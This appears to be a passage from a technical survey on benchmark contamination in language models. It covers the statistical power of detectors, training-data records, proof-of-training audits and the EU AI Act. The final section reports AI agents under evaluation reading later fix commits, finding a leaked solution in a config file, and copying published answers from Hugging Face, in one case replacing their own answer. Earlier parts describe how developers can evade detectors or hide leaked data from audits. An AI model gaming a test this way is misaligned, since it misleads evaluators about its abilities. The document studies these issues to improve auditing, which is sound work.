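Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model, which an auditor can also use to test for contamination. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tunes the model on part of a suspect dataset and measures how much its output changes on the rest. The output changes more if the model had already trained on the dataset. The auditor has to give the provider test items, so the method suits public benchmarks better than private ones.

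*Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) also works from text alone, but it can fail when a developer trained on fewer than half of the samples in a dataset. The paper argues that such cases fall outside dataset inference. That may be reasonable in a dispute over a stolen dataset, but a leak of 10% of a benchmark's items can add 3.5 points to a score, as in the example at the start, and a test with this limit could miss it.

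## How much a clean test result proves

A high *p*-value from a contamination test means only that the data are compatible with no training on the benchmark. The benchmark may be clean, or the test may be too weak to detect a leak. For example, Zarzecki and colleagues ran Post-Hoc Dataset Inference on a small Pythia model. The *p*-value was 0.58 for web pages the model had trained on and 0.40 for pages it hadn't. For European Parliament proceedings, it was close to 1 in both cases.

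*Replication of null results* points out that a null result becomes more ambiguous as a study's power falls. To interpret a clean result, an auditor therefore has to know how large a leak must be for the test to find it.

### The smallest leak a test can find

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, treat a partly leaked benchmark as a mixture. Suppose the model saw a fraction α of the items in training, and a detector gives each item a score, such as its average loss. If the scores of unseen items follow a distribution *P*₀ and those of seen items follow *P*₁, the scores of the whole benchmark follow

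$$Q_\alpha = (1-\alpha)P_0 + \alpha P_1$$

If the model behaves identically on seen and unseen items, *P*₁ equals *P*₀ and no test of that behaviour can find a leak, even if every item leaked. The separability, ρ, measures how far apart the two distributions are:

$$\rho^2 = \mathbb{E}_0\left[\left(\frac{P_1(Y)}{P_0(Y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

Here *Y* is the model's behaviour on an item, and the average is over unseen items. For any test of *m* items with a false-positive rate of τ, Shihab and colleagues prove that

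$$\text{power} \le \tau + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{(1+\alpha^2\rho^2)^m - 1}$$

When the leak is small, the second term is roughly half of αρ√*m*, so detection depends on the product of the fraction exposed (α), the separability (ρ) and the square root of the number of items (√*m*). Finding a leak half as large takes four times as many items. With 500 items, 5% exposure and a separability of 0.2, the second term is 0.11, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate can have at most 16% power.

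A real detector may use only part of this difference. Its efficacy, *e*, is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of the unseen scores. It can't exceed ρ. A leak shifts the benchmark's average score by α*e*√*m* standard errors. For a 5% false-positive rate, the auditor flags averages more than 1.645 standard errors from the clean value, and to cross that line 80% of the time the shift has to be another 0.841 standard errors. Adding these gives the planning formula:

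$$\alpha_{\min} \approx \frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

The AUCs in the table assume bell-shaped scores with the same spread for seen and unseen items.

| Efficacy | Equivalent AUC | Smallest detectable fraction of 500 items | Items needed to find 5% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 56% | 62,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 22% | 9,900 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 11% | 2,500 |

The 62,000 items in the first row are about 12 times as many as the MATH test set contains. With only 500 items and an efficacy of 0.2, a test would find a 5% leak about 8% of the time, barely more often than it would raise a false alarm on a clean benchmark.

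The table also assumes that the auditor knows exactly how unseen items score. If they estimate this from *n*₀ reference items, *m* in the formula becomes

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \left(\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{n_0}\right)^{-1}$$

With 250 reference items, a 500-item benchmark has an effective sample size of only 167. At an efficacy of 0.5, the smallest contaminated fraction the test can detect rises from 22% to 39%. Adding benchmark items can't bring it below 31% unless the auditor also finds more reference items.

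### What efficacy to expect

To measure how well a contamination test works, an auditor needs items known to be in the model's training data and comparable items known not to be. Outsiders rarely have both for a closed model, but experiments on open models give some idea of how effective to assume the test is.

The most discouraging results come from *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used Pythia models saved partway through training to compare texts each model had already processed with texts still waiting in the shuffled queue. Classifiers given only the text couldn't tell the two groups apart. Six detectors on five model sizes had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, and none was significantly better than guessing. Even with an AUC of about 0.54, the top of that margin of error, a test could reliably detect a leak only if it included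 roughly 80% of a 500-item benchmark.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a method that needs much more compute. They trained more than 4,000 models on random halves of a text collection, so that for each text they could compare the loss of models trained on it with the loss of models trained without it. With 128 of these reference models per attack, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models trained for one pass over their data. That corresponds to efficacies of about 0.17 to 0.74, or smallest detectable fractions of 67% to 15% with 500 items. An outside auditor can't copy this method, because it requires the developer's data and training recipe.

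Both studies mainly tested text that a model had seen once. Repetition makes detection easier. When Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

How much a clean result proves also depends on the form of the leak. Shihab and colleagues continued training a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on questions from SQuAD, a reading test, including each question four times. They measured the difference between its average loss on these questions and on held-out ones, then subtracted the same difference for a model that had the same extra training without the questions. The last column below treats the results as efficacies.

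| What the model trained on | Effect, in standard deviations | Smallest detectable fraction of 500 items |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions and answers | 1.01 | 11% |
| Paraphrased questions | 0.70 | 16% |
| Questions with the words shuffled | 0.44 | 25% |
| Answers or explanations only | −0.01 | None |

The rows aren't perfectly comparable, because only 138 of the 200 paraphrases passed the quality checks. The last row is still a warning to auditors, since a leaked answer key could raise a model's test score without changing its loss on the questions.

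### Where the formula failed

Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the formula gives the right number of items. They split a corpus at random into two sets of 700 texts, trained a small model on one set four times over, and estimated how many items a test would need to detect 20% exposure. They did this for 12 combinations of model and corpus, and nine passed their validity checks. One check was that a text-only classifier couldn't tell the two sets apart.

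The formula gave between 14 and 72 items for those nine. Tests of that size had between 1% and 74% power, so all nine fell short of the intended 80%. The researchers could estimate the required number of items in eight cases, and the formula typically gave 59% of that number. In the ninth, the detector that had looked best on the calibration data failed on new texts.

They suspect that the bell-curve approximation breaks down with so few items, and that their permutation test was also conservative, but they didn't separate the two causes. Simulating the test worked better. They repeatedly drew items from the calibration scores, ran the actual test on them and increased the number of items until the test had enough power. The resulting plans had 79% to 92% power in eight cases and used up to twice as many items as necessary. In the ninth case, the procedure did not produce a recommended number.

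This failure matters less for a 500-item audit. The formula gave such small numbers because the models had memorised the texts strongly, with efficacies of 1.7 to 3.5, and averages over hundreds of items follow a bell curve more closely than averages over a few. In an early version of the SQuAD experiment, the formula gave sizes of 208 to 371 items, which was consistent with the sizes at which the tests reached 80% power. However, the researchers tried only sizes that doubled each time. The formula is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of an audit, but an auditor with suitable data should simulate the test.

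### A guaranteed bound that stayed at zero

The same paper offers a lower bound on the exposed fraction that holds with 95% confidence whatever the distribution of the scores. It requires scores between 0 and 1 for three groups: the audited items (*A*), known clean items (*C*) and known seen items (*S*). Writing a bar for each group's average,

$$\alpha_{\text{low}} = \frac{\bar{A} - \bar{C} - \varepsilon_A - \varepsilon_C}{\bar{S} - \bar{C} + \varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_C}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 120}{2n}}$$

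where *n* is the size of the group that each margin ε belongs to. A negative result counts as zero.

With 512 audited items and 250 clean ones, the two margins in the numerator add up to 0.17. The measured gap between seen and clean items was 0.11 to 0.26, so 20% exposure would raise the audited average by only 0.02 to 0.05. This is smaller than the 0.17 that is subtracted from it, and the bound was zero in every trial at this size. Certifying exposure of 10% to 20% would require about 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

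A lower bound above zero would be good evidence of a leak, but a lower bound of zero is uninformative. A developer who wants to show that a benchmark is clean needs an upper bound. *Replication of null results* recommends equivalence tests for this purpose, in which the researcher sets the largest acceptable effect in advance and checks whether the data rule out anything larger. If the audited items score exactly like clean ones on average, the same approximation as before gives a 95% upper limit on exposure of 1.645/(*e*√*m*). With 500 items, that is 15% at an efficacy of 0.5 and 37% at 0.2. The auditor could report "less than 15% exposed, if the efficacy is at least 0.5", which is much more useful than "no evidence of contamination".

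*Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (2026) also looks for positive evidence that a dataset wasn't in the training data. Its method compares how the suspect model and a reference model rank texts by a variant of Min-K% Prob, so it still depends on token probabilities carrying a signal.

### Updating on a clean result

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a benchmark leaked, and runs a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. A leaked benchmark would pass 20% of the time and a clean one 95% of the time. After a clean result, the probability of a leak is

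$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.20}{0.5 \times 0.20 + 0.5 \times 0.95} = 17\%$$

With less power, the same result changes the auditor's belief much less:

| Power | Belief after a clean result, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 32% |
| 80% | 17% | 65% |
| 50% | 34% | 83% |
| 8% | 49% | 90% |

*Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* distinguishes results that support the null hypothesis from data too insensitive to support either hypothesis. The data in the last row are clearly insensitive, because a clean result there is only 1.03 times as likely if the benchmark did not leak as if it did, compared with 4.75 times in the 80% row.

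A test's power also depends on the size of the leak. A test of 500 items with an efficacy of 0.5 detects 22% exposure about 80% of the time and 5% exposure about 14% of the time. If the auditor starts with a 50% probability of no leak and 25% for each of these two sizes, a clean result raises the probability of no leak to 64% and lowers that of the large leak to 7%. The probability of the small leak rises from 25% to 29%, because the test would usually miss it.

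That may be good enough for judging the score. If seeing an item raises accuracy from 60% to 95%, as in the example at the start, the large leak would add nearly 8 points and the small one less than 2. The auditor has some reason to think copied items didn't add 8 points, but can't say that the benchmark is clean.

### Several detectors with the same weakness

Running more detectors strengthens a clean result only if the detectors don't all make the same errors. If three tests each have 50% power and their errors are independent, all three will miss a leak 12.5% of the time. Three clean results would then lower a 50% belief that there was a leak to 13%. If the three tests always agree, the second and third add nothing, and the belief stays at 34%, the same as after one clean result.

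Doctors face the same problem when they combine diagnostic tests. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second is less sensitive among patients whom the first one missed. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives formulas for combined accuracy that account for this dependence. If a second contamination detector finds only 10% of the leaks that the first one missed, a clean result from it lowers the auditor's estimated probability of a leak from 34% to 32%.

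The planning formula makes the cost of dependence easy to calculate. Suppose an auditor averages *k* standardised scores, each with efficacy *e*, and any two of them have a correlation of *c* on unseen items. The combined efficacy is

$$e_k = e\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}}$$

Five uncorrelated detectors, each with an efficacy of 0.2, would have a combined efficacy of 0.45, and the smallest detectable contaminated fraction of 500 items would fall from 56% to 25%. If the detectors had a correlation of 0.9, their combined efficacy would be only 0.21, and the smallest detectable fraction would be 53%.

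Many published detectors work in similar ways. Loss, Min-K% Prob and the ratio of loss to compressed file size all start from the same token probabilities, so they can all miss a leak that barely changes those probabilities. *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) reports tests of 11 versions of detectors that use loss, memorisation or entropy on a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Across nine kinds of text, every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54. *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models* (2025), which concerns models that generate tables of data, found that combining attacks helped until there were about 11, after which the additions were mostly the same attacks with different settings.

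Low correlation between detectors isn't necessarily reassuring either, since detectors that produce only noise are also uncorrelated. Samuel, Zhou and Zou (2024), in *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models*, compared five methods of different kinds and found no correlation above 0.32. OpenAI had reported that DROP and HumanEval, a coding test, were roughly 21% to 25% contaminated for GPT-4, but none of the methods the researchers could run on GPT-4 flagged DROP. Those methods used at most 100 questions per dataset. By the planning formula, reliably finding 25% exposure with 100 questions requires an efficacy of about 1, so the clean results were weak evidence even without OpenAI's figures for comparison.

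Samuel and colleagues also fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on known fractions of several benchmarks, with rewritten answers. No method's results tracked the fraction the model had seen. The model had seen a quarter of GSM8K's training split and none of its test split, yet the Min-K% score changed by 1.75 on the training split and 1.65 on the test split. This kind of spillover also violates the mixture model's assumption that training on some items doesn't change the scores of others.

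An auditor gains more by adding evidence that doesn't depend on token probabilities, such as a comparison of scores on public and unseen questions.

### If the developer wants to pass

The calculations so far assume that the developer isn't trying to fool the test. *Evading Data Contamination Detection for Language Models is (too) Easy* (Dekoninck, Müller and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could evade the detectors then available and still raise its scores. Against such a developer, a test's power may be no higher than its false-positive rate, which would make a clean result equally likely whether or not the developer cheated.

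Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability of no contamination, 40% for an accidental leak and 10% for a deliberate, hidden one. The test detects accidental leaks 80% of the time but hidden ones only 5% of the time. After a clean result, the probabilities are 73% for no contamination, 12% for an accidental leak and 15% for a hidden one. The auditor should therefore be much less worried about an accident but slightly more worried about cheating. Clean results from other detectors that also tend to miss hidden contamination would raise that last probability further.

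## Records and proofs of what a model was trained on

A leak that barely changes a model's behaviour can still appear in a record of its training data. Shihab and colleagues note that their limits on detection apply to tests of behaviour, not to searches of the data or cryptographic records of it. But the developer writes the record, so an auditor needs a way to check that it is true.

### What a useful record holds

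A provenance record is a log of where training data came from, how the developer filtered it and which model was trained on it. For a contamination audit, it needs an entry for every dataset at every stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning, including purchased data and text generated by other models. Each entry should give the source, the collection date, a hash of the files, the version and threshold of every filter, and the number of documents each filter removed. The record also has to link these entries to the released weights, because a developer may train many versions of a model and release only one.

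Soofi S, a German and English model from a publicly funded German consortium, has an unusually detailed record of its training data. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) lists each source with its size, the number of times the model went through it and its share of each training phase. It also lists sources that the team considered but didn't use. For one licensed newspaper archive, which made up 1.3% of the first phase, it gives only totals.

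One of the smallest entries is QA-base, a set of reworded benchmark questions. It was supposed to draw only on the benchmarks' training splits, which developers are allowed to train on.

| Entry | QA-base | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Training splits of 25 standard benchmarks | Whether each benchmark has a training split |
| Processing | Reworded by machine, in English and German | A sample against the original questions |
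| Size | 1.43 billion English and 1.87 billion German tokens | The published files |
| Stage | Second phase, about 0.05% of the data | The training settings and logs |
| Weights | The version saved after step 1,056,000 | A hash of the released file |

### Test questions labelled as training data

The check in the first row would have found a serious mistake. Shortly after the release in July 2026, outsiders found reworded questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, in the published QA-base files, including questions from its Diamond subset. GPQA has no training split, but the whole test is on the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face under the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by label. The consortium confirmed the error and found that three other benchmarks had got in the same way, though it hadn't reported scores on those.

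The consortium had tracked the model's scores during training and seen nothing odd. During the second phase, its score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, with no sudden jump. Its score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 18.3 points over the same period.

It is hard to say how much of the 11-point rise was inflation. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano offers a rough comparison, because it has the same architecture but different training data. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), Soofi S originally led it by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond. Soofi S leads by only 1.1 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU and trails by 0.2 points on MMLU-Pro. A leak would produce this pattern. But Soofi S also leads by 16.8 points on a set of competition mathematics problems, so its training data may have improved some skills much more than others.

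Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from their results, recalculated the averages for every model and published a corrected QA-base. The released weights are unchanged, so anyone who tests them on GPQA will still get a contaminated score. The consortium now also checks each dataset against a list of approved splits and searches the final training mixture for n-grams from its test questions. The list addresses the actual mistake, but the search probably wouldn't have caught it, since the leaked questions were reworded and partly translated, and Spiesberger and colleagues found that n-gram filters miss most such copies.

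An auditor with only the written record would have learned correctly that QA-base existed, how big it was and when the model trained on it, but would have been misinformed about its contents. Outsiders could discover the error because they had the files. Members of the project told The Decoder that the episode shows the value of open data, which seems fair. They also pointed to a re-test on withheld questions that confirmed the main results, but that re-test came from a member of the consortium.

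### A codebase in the training data

In the second case, outsiders had no data to search. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, also from July 2026, announced a model that Cursor, a maker of coding software, had trained jointly with SpaceXAI. The announcement omits the model's score on CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark. In a footnote, Cursor explains that an old snapshot of its codebase had accidentally got into the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on CursorBench. It says the exact impact is unclear and that it has removed the snapshot from the data for future models. However, Cursor's product page for Grok 4.5 lists a CursorBench result.

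The snapshot presumably helped because some CursorBench tasks draw on that code. If so, this is what Angulo and colleagues call derivative contamination, in which a model trains on a test's source material, whether or not it sees the test itself. A search of the training data for the tasks' wording might have found nothing. But a dated entry for "Cursor codebase" in a training record would have been enough for someone who knew where the tasks came from to recognize the overlap. Cursor was well placed to do so because it wrote the benchmark and supplied trillions of tokens of training data. An outside auditor would need both the developer's record and the benchmark owner's list of sources.

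That auditor would also want evidence that the snapshot is gone. Cursor has since trained Grok 4.7 with SpaceXAI and reports a score of 48.6% for it on CursorBench 4.1. The promise in the footnote matters for that score, and only the training records could confirm that the company kept it.

### Integrity and completeness

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has altered a record since the developer wrote it (integrity), but they cannot show that the developer left nothing out (completeness).

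To make later changes to a log detectable, the developer includes a hash of the previous entry in each new one, signs the entries and regularly gives the latest hash to someone else. If the developer then changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Updating the later entries to match would make the final hash differ from the one already shared.

If a developer leaves a dataset out of the training log, an auditor who checks the log won't find a mismatch. A developer could train on 401 files, log only 400 of them and sign an internally consistent record. The auditor could prove that any of the 400 files is in the log, but couldn't conclude that the last file wasn't used in training just because it isn't logged.

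Comparing the number of tokens a model trained on with the total size of its listed datasets gives some protection against omissions. Soofi S trained for 1,056,000 steps of 25,165,824 tokens each, or 26.6 trillion tokens, before a final stage on very long documents. If the listed datasets came to much less than that, even after counting repeats, some data would be missing from the list. But Droste and colleagues took most dataset sizes from the datasets' own web pages, which count tokens in different ways. They estimate that the second phase had 6.30 trillion tokens available, and the model trained on 6.58 trillion. They attribute the difference, which is 85 times the size of QA-base, to going through the data slightly more than once. These estimates are too rough to show whether a dataset as small as QA-base is missing. Exact counts would help, though a dishonest developer could still hide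 a dataset by overstating the size of another.

To test completeness properly, the auditor has to check that the listed data, and nothing else, produces the released weights.

### Checking a record by retraining

The obvious check is to repeat the whole training run, which costs as much as the original. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a cheaper one, which they call proof-of-training-data. It has two parts. The first stops the developer from choosing a convenient starting point or data order:

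1. The developer hashes every training example *d*₁ to *d*ₐ, joins the hashes to a short random number *r* and hashes the result to get a seed, *s* = H(H(*d*₁), …, H(*d*ₐ), *r*).
2. A public procedure turns the seed into the model's initial weights and the order of the examples.
3. The developer trains the model and regularly saves its weights. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, and the training between two checkpoints is a segment.

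The seed depends on the training data, so changing a single character in the data gives different initial weights and a completely different order of training examples. Without this rule, a developer could start from weights close to the finished model's, or design examples that move the weights wherever it wants, and so produce a false training history that ends at the finished model.

In the second part, the developer gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints, and the auditor tests them:

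4. The auditor recomputes the seed and checks the initial weights and the data order.
5. For a sample of examples, the auditor checks whether the model had just learned them at the point where the record places them.
6. The auditor looks for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints.
7. The auditor retrains some segments and compares the results with the recorded checkpoints.

Step 5 relies on models briefly overfitting to whatever they have just seen. For an example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues measure

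$$M(d, W) = \text{average loss on held-out examples} - \text{loss on } d$$

This is usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trains on *d*, then declines. If a developer invents a checkpoint or skips some of the listed data, the peak is missing.

In step 7, hardware noise means that even honest retraining won't reproduce the weights exactly. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the recorded checkpoints on either side of a segment, and Ŵᵢ is the auditor's result from retraining it, the error is

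$$\frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\right)}$$

The ratio is how far apart the two versions ended up, divided by how far the weights moved during the segment. The auditor rejects the segment if this ratio exceeds a tolerance set from honest runs.

Choi and colleagues ran most of their tests on a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which they trained for 18,000 steps with a checkpoint every 1,000. They simulated developers who joined two different runs together, filled a gap with invented checkpoints, or left out between 5% and 95% of a segment's data. The tests exposed all of these. The memorisation pattern also appeared in Pythia models of up to 1 billion parameters. With 1% of the examples sampled, the new tests used 1.3% as much computing as the training run. Retraining would add another 5.6% for each of the 18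 segments retrained.

Undeclared data matters most to a contamination auditor, but it is harder to find. Step 5 can't detect it, because the auditor has no copy of the hidden examples to test. The other two steps did detect large additions. When the researchers added 50% more text of the same kind to one segment, or 5% of a different kind, the weights changed by a suspicious amount and retraining gave a different result. They acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of hidden data in a few segments.

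A leaked benchmark is easily small enough for an audit to miss. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, five copies were enough to raise scores. Five copies of 500 questions, at 200 tokens each, come to 500,000 tokens, about as many as the GPT-2 model processed in one of its 18,000 training steps. If all the copies were in one segment and the auditor retrained two segments at random, the auditor would have an 11% chance of even checking the right one.

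The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own text during training and the developer can't hash that text in advance. The auditor has to see nearly everything the developer owns. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust.

### Recording every step

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shortens the segments to single steps. At each step, the software records a hash of the data and short fingerprints of the weights before and after, then adds this record to a signed chain. The fingerprint after one step has to match the fingerprint before the next, so a developer can't insert an unrecorded step. A developer could still record a false step by listing ordinary text while training on something else. To catch that, the software repeats a random sample of steps and compares the results.

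The system was tested on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. At the largest size, with 1% of steps repeated, training took up to 19% longer and needed up to 11% more memory. The system almost always detected hidden data when there was enough of it to deliberately corrupt a model.

The chance of catching a smaller leak depends on how many steps it touches. If the system repeats a random fraction *p* of the steps and the developer falsified *k* of them,

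$$P(\text{caught}) = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

If the system repeats 1% of training steps (*p* = 1%), it would catch hidden questions 95% of the time when they are spread over 300 steps, but only 5% of the time when they are packed into five. Packing them is easy in a large run. For example, one step of Soofi S's main training had room for about 250 copies of a 100,000-token benchmark. To catch five falsified steps 95% of the time, the system would have to repeat 45% of all steps.

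With a complete record of this kind, an auditor can reliably confirm that a particular passage was or wasn't in the data, which ordinary logs don't allow. The check covers only exact text. A search of such a record for Soofi S's data could have correctly returned "no" for every original GPQA question that QA-base contained only in reworded form.

In the practical version, the guarantee also depends on a scrambled program that runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't copy or imitate it. The auditor needs the model's initial state, as well as its final weights to compare with the last fingerprint. Liu and Sharma offer no certificate for models that outsiders can reach only through the developer's servers, which include most of the leading ones. For those models, an auditor would have to get the weights from the developer.

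Repeating training steps at random wastes time if false steps look unusual. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) audits companies that fine-tune models for others, and concentrates on steps where the loss or the size of the update changes oddly. In two tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this cut audit time by 49% and 67% compared with uniform sampling. When the false steps looked normal, the audit took 38% longer, and a few test questions in a large batch might well look normal. The largest prototype fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

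### Zero-knowledge proofs and attested training

All these methods require someone to repeat part of the training with the real data. A zero-knowledge proof of training would avoid that. The developer would publish commitments to the data and the weights, then prove that training on that data produced those weights, without revealing either. Even one undeclared example would make the proof fail.

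Proving a full training run takes far too long for large models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes an earlier system, zkDL, as reaching tens of millions of parameters. Liu and Sharma put its proving time at under a second per update for 10 million parameters. At one second each, Soofi S's 1,056,000 steps would take 12 days to prove, but Soofi S has about 3,000 times as many parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to parameter count, the proof would take about a century. *VeriLoRA* instead proves fine-tuning with LoRA on specified data, which doesn't establish what the underlying model was trained on in pretraining.

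Some proofs make a weaker claim that is easier to establish. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to an approved dataset without verifying how the training was done. This could reassure a hospital that wants a model trained on certified records, but a contamination auditor needs to know what other data the model was trained on.

In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a protocol in which the developer commits to a model's weights, the auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves the committed model's loss on that text. This doesn't prove anything about the training data, although "PoT" stands for "proof of training". They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for 512 tokens on a 13-billion-parameter model, based on timing the parts of the calculation separately and adding them up.

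An auditor could still use this to run a loss-based contamination test on a closed model and know that the developer hadn't faked the numbers. At 131 seconds per question, 500 questions would take 18 hours. The test itself would be no more powerful than before.

A model can also be trained inside secure hardware of the kind described earlier for running private tests. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) notes that most of the secure enclaves now available are on ordinary processors, where training a large model is often impractical. Its method keeps the model and the checking software in the enclave, sends the heavy calculations to an unprotected graphics chip and rechecks some of them at random. Newer graphics chips can protect the whole calculation, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that their signature covers the software loaded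 at launch. The training program itself would therefore have to hash each batch of data that arrives later and sign the list of hashes.

Physical access is a further problem. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), makers of this hardware have tended to give up resistance to physical attacks in return for speed. That is reasonable when a customer rents machines from a cloud company and trusts it not to open them, but in a contamination audit, the developer being audited may own the machines and could open them.

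| Method | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-training-data | Sampled segments | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training, plus retraining |
| Training Witnesses | Every step recorded, 1% repeated | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time |
| ReplayAudit | Sampled steps of LoRA fine-tuning | 7 billion | Depends on the sample |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Every step | Tens of millions | Out of reach for large models |
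| zkLLMPoT | Loss on chosen text | 13 billion (estimated) | 131 seconds per 512 tokens |

### What EU law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires two kinds of disclosure from developers of general-purpose models, and neither involves proofs like these. Article 53 requires a public summary of the training content, on a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The template covers public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text. They must also list the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content taken, with a lighter rule for small companies.

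A benchmark is nearly always far below these thresholds. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in one phase, so the consortium could have covered it with a general description. Cursor's codebase would probably have come under a broad category too. A large public dataset that contains test questions would appear by name, so an auditor would at least know where to search.

The second disclosure goes to the AI Office on request. Under Annex XI of the Act, it must describe the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. An official could use this requirement to ask which benchmark filters the developer ran at which stage. But the annex doesn't specifically require a list of benchmarks found in the data or the results of an overlap search, and the Act exempts open-source models from this documentation unless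 they pose a systemic risk. The documents are also confidential, so an outside auditor would have to get the same information from the developer.

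## Answers found during the test itself

A model with tools may find the answers while it takes the test, so even a complete and accurate training record can't show that its score is uncontaminated. Angulo and colleagues call this acquired contamination. It can affect a benchmark written after the model's training ended, and one run but not the next. For example, if an evaluator tests an agent first offline and then with web access, the agent can copy answers from the web only in the second run.

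Angulo and colleagues argue that a benchmark's owner can't certify in advance that scores will be unaffected by answers found during the test, so whoever runs the test has to record the controls with each score. Few do. Of the 21 documents they reviewed in which the tested system could look up answers, only one, a third-party report, described the controls in full.

Contamination of this kind is easier to measure than exposure in training. The evaluator can estimate a_unseen by removing the source of the answer and running the same model on the same question again. Once a model is trained, the evaluator cannot do the same for its training data.

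### Answers left in the test environment

If the project code in a SWE-bench Verified task comes with its full version history, that history may include the later commit (a saved change) that fixed the bug, which the model can read without going online. After users of the benchmark noticed agents doing this, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test logs. It found Claude Opus 4 looking at later commits, including one that changed related tests, but found no case of the model reading the fix.

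CAISI also discovered that it had accidentally left a solution in a configuration file for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and that agents had found it. Yang and colleagues' audit of agent set-ups showed that such leaks aren't rare. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which restricting access to later commits lowered measured performance, which suggests that agents had been using those commits.

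### Answers on the open web

Many public benchmarks are on the web with their answers, so an agent that searches the web during a test may find the question and its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happened with three search agents from Perplexity, an AI search company. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard expert questions, each agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face for about 3.4% of the questions. The rates on two other benchmarks were between 1% and 4%. In one logged case, the agent replaced its own answer with the published one.

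On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents scored higher on the affected questions than on the others, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran those questions. Accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, and 3% of questions were affected, copying from Hugging Face added about half a point to the overall score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at sites beyond Hugging Face. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of mainly medical questions. They counted how often its searches returned a suspicious address, such as a dataset host or an exam site, and how often it then opened a page that revealed the answer.

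| Benchmark | Questions | Suspicious address | Answer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 1,556 | 507 (24%) |
| MMLU (medical part) | 544 | 162 | 42 (8%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 95 | 9 (3%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 401 | 34 (3%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 72 | 3 (2%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 994 | 23 (1%) |

On MedMCQA, the agent correctly answered about 95% of the 507 questions with detected leaks and about 85% of the rest. If the two groups were equally difficult, finding the leaked answers added about 2.5 points to its score. Web search added about 15 points in total, so most of the gain came from legitimate research or from leaks the detector missed.

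Wang and colleagues put the largest score inflation at 4%, on Humanity's Last Exam, but their data don't support a figure that high. The 4% matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 with no suspicious address (20.8%). The agent found the answers to only three questions, which could have added at most about 2 points. The two groups are also so small that chance could explain the gap.

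Contamination rates on the same benchmark can differ greatly between agents, so a rate measured for one agent can't be applied to another. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions, compared with 3% for Tongyi. Han and colleagues also tested search agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. The researchers suspect that some of the search tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

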